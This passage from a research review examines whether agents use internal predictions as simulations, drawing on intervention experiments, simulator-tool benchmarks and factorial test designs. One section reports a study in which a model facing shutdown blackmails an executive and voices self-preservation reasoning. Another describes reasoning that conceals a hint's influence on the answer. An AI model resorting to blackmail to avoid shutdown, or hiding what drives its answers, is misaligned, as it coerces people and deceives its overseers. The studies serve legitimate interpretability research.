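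Even then, a small effect is ambiguous, because the model may use its reasoning but notice that the new step is wrong. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) inserted a plausible but incorrect argument for the worse of two actions in ALFWorld, a text-based game about household tasks. The original model followed the argument in 81.75% of cases, but a version trained to evaluate actions did so in only 28.25%. The trained model had become better at rejecting bad arguments but still used its own reasoning, since its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 80.75% without it.

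### Resampling from one sentence onward

A sentence that the model would not have written itself often fits badly with the text around it. The model may ignore the sentence or contradict it a few lines later. The experiment then underestimates how much the same idea would affect the model's actions if the model had generated it itself.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a model working as an email assistant. The model learns that it is about to be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair, and it sometimes resorts to blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as ones raising doubts, suggesting alternatives or pointing out consequences. Sentences that they wrote or took from another model or context barely changed how often the model chose blackmail.

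They also had the model write the next sentence many times, kept the versions with the intended meaning, and let it continue from those. The versions all follow the same earlier text and differ only through random sampling, which works like random assignment. These sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

The two methods differed much less in their immediate effects than in their effects on final decisions. Handwritten sentences led to a change of plan in the nearby text in 64.7% of blackmail cases, and resampled ones in 67.4%. The larger difference may therefore arise later, when the model returns to its original plan.

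Resampling does not isolate a predicted consequence, though, because a sampled sentence might again contain a decision, as in "This would destroy his family, so I won't do it".

If researchers remove a sentence, the model may express the same idea later, much as backup heads can replace a missing signal. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the idea no longer appeared. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the decision. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. However, this method may exaggerate the importance of plans, because when no plan for blackmail appears anywhere in the text, the model may already have decided against blackmail for some other reason.

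Written reasoning can also pass on an influence that it never mentions. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, which was a professor's wrong answer. They selected reasoning that reached this answer without mentioning the professor. As they pasted longer pieces of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint, the model became steadily more likely to give the professor's answer. The text affected the answer, but the stated reasons did not fully explain it. Similarly, a consequence that an agent writes down may influence its action even if something else led the agent to write it.

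### Agents with a simulator as a tool

An agent can also use a separate world model to predict what would happen. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models this option in four tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, navigating to a place, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. At each step, the agent chose an action and either carried it out or tried it in the simulator, which added its result to the record of the episode. The simulator was a copy of the task, so its forecasts were accurate.

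The table shows the share of episodes in which each model used the simulator at least once, and each model's average success rate without and with access to it.

| Model | Used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | over 99% | 35% | 27% |
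| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

The small average gains of the two GPT-5 models are weak evidence that simulation helped. Qian and colleagues also tested the models on four sets of questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. GPT-5 never used the generator, yet its score on each set changed by one point, so differences this small can arise without simulation. GPT-5's rise from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake is more promising. All nine models came out in 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may make better use of a simulator.

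Success fell further when the researchers made agents simulate each action before taking it. The rules of the test may partly explain the drop. In the procedure Qian and colleagues describe, a simulation uses one of the agent's limited steps, just as a real action does, so an agent could run out of steps even if it understood every forecast.

With help from GPT-4o, the researchers also classified how simulations had helped or harmed. In the four agent tasks, models often repeated the same actions or kept revising their plans without making progress. Some misread the simulated outcome, and others discounted it and became more confident in a mistaken belief. On the image questions, models often sent the video generator vague requests and then misread the ambiguous pictures it returned. They also tended to use the generator to confirm a single guess instead of comparing several possibilities.

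Agents that ran more simulations succeeded less often, but this correlation doesn't show that the extra simulations did harm. Agents may simulate more when an episode is already going badly.

### Not simulating, or not acting on the result

An agent may fail to benefit from a simulator because it doesn't simulate, or because it simulates and then doesn't act on the result. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time when it acts on a simulation's result and 50% of the time otherwise. Agent A simulates in 10% of episodes and always acts on the result. Agent B always simulates but acts on the result in only 10% of episodes. Both succeed 54% of the time. If researchers made both agents simulate in every episode, A's success rate would rise to 90% and B's would stay at 54%.

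In the experiments by Qian and colleagues, forcing agents to simulate did not produce a gain like agent A's. This suggests that reluctance to simulate was not the only problem, although simulating also used up steps, which makes the comparison less clear.

An agent may also fail to simulate when it judges that it should. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares models' judgements about whether a task needs an external tool with whether they call one. For one large Qwen model, correct judgements followed by wrong actions were 42.58 percentage points more common than wrong judgements followed by correct actions. For the version that reasons before acting, the difference was 1.96 points.

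Asking an agent what would happen can make these failures hard to tell apart. In three cases, the model that Okcu and colleagues studied correctly reported that a direction was blocked but still chose it. The researchers asked for the report separately, so the model may not have predicted the collision while it was choosing. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), by contrast, the model calculates a value for each option in the same text as its choice. If it then picks an option with a lower value, it has failed to act on its own calculation.

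Comparing an agent with an ideal player can also confuse different causes of failure. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) explains that if the ideal player can see facts hidden from the agent, the agent's shortfall includes the effect of not knowing them. To measure only the effect of not acting on what the agent knows, researchers have to limit the ideal player to the same information.

Qian and colleagues varied whether agents had access to forecasts, but not what the forecasts showed. To test directly whether an agent acts on its simulations, researchers could make the simulator return a false result, such as the ice breaking on a safe square of the frozen lake. If the agent then avoids that square more often than when the simulator shows the ice holding, the forecast has changed the agent's action.

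## Does an effect on action show that the prediction is used as a simulation?

An effect on action does not show that the prediction is used as a simulation. If a researcher edits a state inside an agent and the action changes, the state influences the action, but it may do so as an intention or a command rather than a forecast. Four further tests help distinguish these cases. If the agent is using the state as a simulation, its new action should suit the content of the edited prediction, and its response to the edit should reverse when its goal reverses. Editing the predicted result of an option the agent rejected should be able to change its choice. The prediction should also change with the action the agent is considering.

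### Forecast, intention and command

A *forecast* describes what will happen, and it is wrong if something else happens. An *intention* specifies what the agent will try to bring about, and the agent acts until the world matches it. A *command* triggers a particular movement. For example, a traveller's belief that the 8:15 train will be crowded is a forecast, their plan to reach Leeds by ten is an intention, and the signals to their leg muscles are commands.

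Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, calls a state *thetic* if it should fit the world and *telic* if the world should be made to fit it. Philosophers usually distinguish beliefs from desires in this way, but Yetman thinks the distinction may also apply to much simpler states.

Forecasts and intentions are easy to confuse in a network because both carry information about the future. The Sokoban probes decoded where the agent would later push a box, but the decoded information could be a forecast of the push or a decision to make it. The probes' accuracy doesn't show which, because an intention also matches the later push whenever the agent carries it out.

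Suppose each door in the two-door example leads to a room, and in some episodes the passages cross, so that turning left leads to the right-hand room. The table shows which way the agent turns after a researcher writes one state into it.

| Edited state | Avoids the trap, straight passages | Seeks the trap, straight passages | Avoids the trap, crossed passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: the trap is in the right-hand room | Left | Right | Right |
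| Intention: get to the left-hand room | Left | Left | Right |
| Command: turn left | Left | Left | Left |

If the agent always avoids the trap and the passages never cross, all three edits have the same effect. A probe can't separate the states either, because they always vary together in these episodes.

### Does the new action suit the edited prediction?

Yetman explains why a state's content has to matter to what the system does with the example of someone who soaks up spilled milk with a map of Toronto, using the map but not the information on it. To test whether content matters in a robot reaching for a cup, a researcher could shift the cup's predicted position by 5, 10 and 15 centimetres and check whether the gripper moves by matching amounts. The robot is less likely to be using the prediction's content if it freezes, makes the same movement after every edit, or reacts just as strongly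 to an edit to the predicted colour of the wall.

For language models, Harding (2023) similarly requires in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that an edit change the output "in an expected way". For example, a model that has read "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If researchers erase the information about whether the subject is singular, the probabilities should move towards 50% each. A switch to "was" would also make the model worse at the task, but it would not show that the model had been using that information.

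Some edits to a prediction can't test whether its content affects action. Zhou and colleagues replaced an imagined future with noise, which showed how little a robot policy needs the finished video, but not whether the robot's movements follow what a video depicts.

An edit that inserts a command can also pass this test. If the edit writes "move 10 centimetres left" into the robot, the gripper will move by the expected amount even though the robot has predicted nothing. To rule this out, the researcher has to change the robot's goal.

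### Does the response reverse with the goal?

Giving the agent opposite goals can expose a fat-handed edit, and it also helps to tell a forecast from an intention or a command. If the agent's response to the same edit doesn't reverse when its goal does, the edited state is probably not a forecast of where the trap is.

Animal psychologists use a related test called *outcome devaluation*. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) describes two experiments in which hungry rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind whether they pressed or not. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated within each session in the second. The researchers then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned and a control group an aversion to the free food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever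 but delivered no food.

In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less. General sickness or fear can't easily explain this, because the control rats had also acquired an aversion, and follow-up tests confirmed that it was about as strong. Pressing produced no food during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned to press less by tasting the food again. They must have drawn on what they had already learned about which food the lever produced. If the sight of the lever alone had triggered their pressing, they would have carried on.

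In later experiments, Adams found that devaluation no longer reduced pressing after more extensive training. An agent can therefore fail a goal-reversal test because its behaviour has become habitual, even if it once chose by predicting the outcome.

The rat experiments changed the value of an outcome without changing the animal's prediction. With a network, researchers can change both. They can tell an agent to seek the trap, insert a forecast of a trap on the left, and compare its action with what it does after the same edit under its usual goal. As in the test without food, they shouldn't retrain the agent on the new goal, because it could then learn a new response. The agent must also be able to pursue both goals without any edits.

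Some forecasts fail the test because they already take the goal into account. For example, inserting the prediction "going left will earn a low score" should make the agent go right whatever its instructions. MuZero's value estimates are forecasts of this kind. Something that fails the test therefore can't be a forecast of the trap's position, but it could still be a forecast of reward.

### Can the predicted result of a rejected option change the choice?

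An agent that compares options needs some estimate of what each would lead to, including the ones it turns down. Suppose an agent predicts 5 coins behind the left door and 3 behind the right, and chooses the right door with probability

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(L − R))

where L and R are the predicted numbers of coins. The agent goes right 12% of the time. If a researcher raises R from 3 to 4, this should rise to 27%, and if they raise it to 7, to 88%. Raising both predictions by 4 should change nothing. If the agent's goal is to collect as few coins as possible, raising R alone should make the right door less likely.

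If R could rise far above L without affecting the choice, that would count against simulation. The network might never compare its forecast for the right door with the one for the left, or it might forecast only the result of an action it has already selected. However, an agent may drop an option early, as a chess player does with an obviously bad move, and an edit made after that point would have no effect even if the agent had compared the options.

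A pair of scores for "go left" and "go right" would respond to these edits in the same way, except when the goal is to collect few coins. The test therefore works best when combined with goal reversal.

Finding R in the network is harder than finding a forecast of what the agent will do, because ordinary logs contain no results for rejected options. In a simulator, researchers can save the situation, run each option from that point and train a probe on all the results.

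Agents can learn to answer questions about actions nobody took. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network without building in any notion of causality. Each episode used a new system of five variables that influenced one another, one of them hidden. In one version, the network could set a variable to 5 on each of four steps and observe the others. The experimenters then set a variable to −5, and the network picked a variable and received its value as a reward. Picking at random gives an average reward of −1.25, and avoiding only the altered variable gives an average of 0. To pick the highest value consistently, the network has to predict the effects of a change it has never seen.

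In another version, the network had to predict what would have happened if the previous change had been different. Dasgupta and colleagues report that trained networks could make these counterfactual predictions in systems that were new to them. The researchers measured rewards and did not edit the networks' internal states, so the experiments do not show how the networks represented the alternatives.

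### Does the prediction change with the hypothetical action?

The trap's position doesn't depend on what the agent does, so an agent can predict it and act on the prediction without simulating anything. A simulation of consequences has to predict different outcomes for actions that would lead to different outcomes. To test for one, a researcher holds the observation fixed, changes only the hypothetical action, and compares the change in the prediction with the change in the real outcome. If the real outcomes differ but the prediction stays the same, or changes in the wrong way, the network is not simulating the action's consequences.

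Several studies from 2026 found that learned world models fail this test even when they receive the action as an explicit input. One reason is the data. *AnyGoal* (2026) shows that a model trained on recordings of a policy π can fit them by learning

T^π(s′ | s) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) da

where s is the current state, s′ the next state and a the action. The left-hand side leaves out the action. If a car in the recordings brakes at every red light, a model can learn that cars slow down at red lights without learning that brakes slow cars down.

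Even a model that uses the action can learn the wrong effects from recordings. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives the example of a skipper who feels the current and steers against it. A model whose only observation is the camera image can't separate the effect of the rudder from that of the current. Recordings from an autopilot that steers from the same image, with some random variation, avoid this problem. But if the autopilot never turns hard, they can't show what a hard turn would do. The data can reveal that hard turns are missing, but not that the person steering used information the model lacked.

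In *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, Subramanian (2026) measured how strongly a small model responded to its action input. The model predicted an encoded version of the next observation of a soft object under force. Subramanian ran the simulator forward from the same saved state with two different commands. In 41.5% of cases the next observations were identical, because the object's movement was too small to show up. No model could learn the difference from those images, so Subramanian separately analyzed the 579 cases with the clearest visible differences. In these, the squared change in the prediction was typically only 0.5% of the squared change in the encoded outcome for one trained model and 2.2% for another, or about 7% and 15% in terms of distance.

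When Subramanian disturbed the encoded scene by as much as the outcomes differed, the models' predictions changed far more than when he changed the action. In four trained models, supplying the wrong action at moments when the command changed altered the error on recorded futures by at most 0.04%, so a test on recorded data alone would have missed the failure.

Larger robot models can have a similar fault. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by making the gripper release an object early, and ran the altered sequences to see which failed. On the LIBERO-Goal tasks, a released model predicted success for 79% of 484 action sequences that had failed. Given one successful and one failed sequence, it assigned the higher value to the successful one about half the time, no better than chance.

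Further training on the altered actions and their real results reduced the false predictions of success to 30% and raised the ranking score from 0.50 to 0.74. However, a model can make few false predictions of success and still be poor at distinguishing success from failure. On another set of tasks, LIBERO-10, the original model predicted success for only 2.5% of failures because it predicted failure for almost everything, including 99.7% of the successful sequences. The better predictions also did not make the robot more successful, though there was little room for improvement. Averaged over four sets of tasks, it succeeded in 96.6% of trials, compared with 96.8% after the same amount of ordinary training.

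A model's predictions may also depend on the action but favour the wrong one. In *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) kept a recorded starting point and outcome fixed and searched for nearby actions that, according to the model, explained the outcome better than the action actually taken. They found such actions in four environments, but carrying them out led further from the recorded outcome. A planner aiming for that outcome would therefore have chosen a worse action. When they penalised these errors in training, success on a strict version of a navigation task rose from 82.0% to 95.8%.

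Training on the results of alternative actions can help. Radha and Goktas (2026), in *UWM-JEPA*, built a model whose prediction depends on

H(a) = H₀ + aH₁

where H₀ governs how the situation develops by itself and H₁ how the action a changes it. After training on recorded futures, H₁ was only about 3% as large as H₀. After training on simulated results of freshly sampled actions, the two were about equal in size. The model then judged a hidden object's direction of movement correctly in 77% of cases with the right actions and 64% with wrong ones. However, an older kind of recurrent network gave the same answer for all 500 test cases whatever the action, despite the same training targets. Suitable data isn't always enough.

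Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, trained models on the difference between two runs from one saved state:

Δz = z(action taken) − z(reference action)

where z is the encoded future. Both runs also share the same random noise. This training reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4% compared with a model that saw both runs but never compared them.

The test is easy to run on all of these models because they receive the action as an input. In a policy without such an input, researchers must find where the network represents the action it is considering, edit that representation, and check whether the predicted consequences change to match the edited action.

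An agent that passes the test can predict what would follow from an action before it acts. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) explains that a counterfactual about a past episode must also take into account what really happened, because the outcome may reveal something, such as a slippery road, that the driver couldn't see beforehand.

### When does a network use a state as a representation?

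Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input:

- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property. A successful probe shows this.
- *Use*: the system uses that information in its task. Removing the information, while leaving everything else unchanged, should make the output worse in the expected way.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations can be wrong about the property. Where they are, correcting them should improve the output in the expected way.

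One of her examples is a language model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. The suggested explanation is that the model takes "waltzes" for a verb. If so, changing only that information from "verb" to "noun" should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. Similarly, if a robot drops a cup because it mispredicted where the cup would be, correcting the prediction should help it keep hold of the cup.

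Harding treats these interventions as ideals that real experiments can only approximate. Nobody can check that an edit leaves every other property unchanged, or test every way later layers might read the information. She suggests training several probes for the target property and for others the edit might disturb, and checking the edit against all of them.

Yetman accepts the first criterion but objects to the requirement of possible misrepresentation. Harding wants errors in a representation to explain failures, but Yetman points out that the same map can lead one driver to the right place and another, who reads it upside down, reliably to the wrong one. A map that is accurate only about Toronto's highways also works perfectly for a driver who never leaves them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers the misrepresentation criterion redundant for deciding when a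 language model has beliefs.

Yetman also objects that Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time. A map of Toronto should help explain how its owner gets between any two parts of the city, not just along one route. Yetman therefore requires that the information support robust behaviour in a range of situations and help cause that behaviour.

This objection matters for telling forecasts from commands. In an agent that always avoids the trap, the command "turn left" can meet all three of Harding's criteria for representing a trap on the right. A probe can read the trap's position from the command, erasing it makes the agent choose at random, and correcting it when it is wrong makes the agent avoid the trap again. Strictly, Harding's rule that an edit should leave other properties unchanged should forbid such an edit, because it also changes the command. But within that one task, the trap's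 position and the command can't be separated. They can be separated when the goal or the passages change, as Yetman's demand for a wider range of situations would require.

### A factorial experiment

A factorial experiment varies several factors in every combination. For the two-door agent, the researcher edits whether the agent predicts a trap in the left-hand room (L = 1 or 0) and in the right-hand room (R = 1 or 0). The researcher also varies the goal (G = 1 for avoiding traps, −1 for seeking them) and the passages (M = 1 for straight, −1 for crossed). Running all 16 combinations on 200 saved scenes, once with the real edit and once with a matched random edit, takes 6,400 runs.

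The agent needs to be trained with traps in both rooms, one room or neither, under both goals and both layouts. Otherwise some edits would create situations unlike any it has met. The unedited agent should also perform well in every combination.

With E = R − L, each kind of state predicts a different probability of turning left:

Forecast: 0.5 + 0.4 × E × G × M

Intention: 0.5 + 0.4 × E × M

Command: 0.5 + 0.4 × E

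What a researcher takes for a forecast may instead be an intention, which here favours a room, or a command, which favours a turn. Averaged over all goals and layouts, the effects of a forecast or an intention on turning left would cancel out, so the average treatment effect would be nonzero only for a command, which involves no prediction.

The same runs test whether the prediction for a rejected option affects the choice. An agent that avoids traps and predicts one only in the right-hand room turns left with probability 0.9 when the passages are straight. If the researcher removes the predicted trap from the right-hand room, the probability should fall to 0.5, although the prediction for the chosen left-hand room has not changed.

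To test whether the prediction depends on the action, the researcher runs both turns from each saved scene and trains a probe on what the agent finds. They then make the agent consider turning left and then right in the same scene, without letting it move. If only one room contains a trap, the predictions for the two turns should differ, and crossing the passages should swap them. If the predictions change as expected, the researcher can exchange them and see whether the agent's choice changes.

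Real agents may combine these roles. Suppose the probability of turning left is

0.5 + 0.1 × E + 0.3 × E × G × M

When the passages are straight and the only predicted trap is in the right-hand room, this agent turns left 90% of the time if it avoids traps and 30% if it seeks them. The rates would be 90% and 10% if the edited state worked only as a forecast, and 90% in both cases if it worked only as a command. The edited state therefore works mostly as a forecast, but it also pushes the agent to the left whatever its goal.
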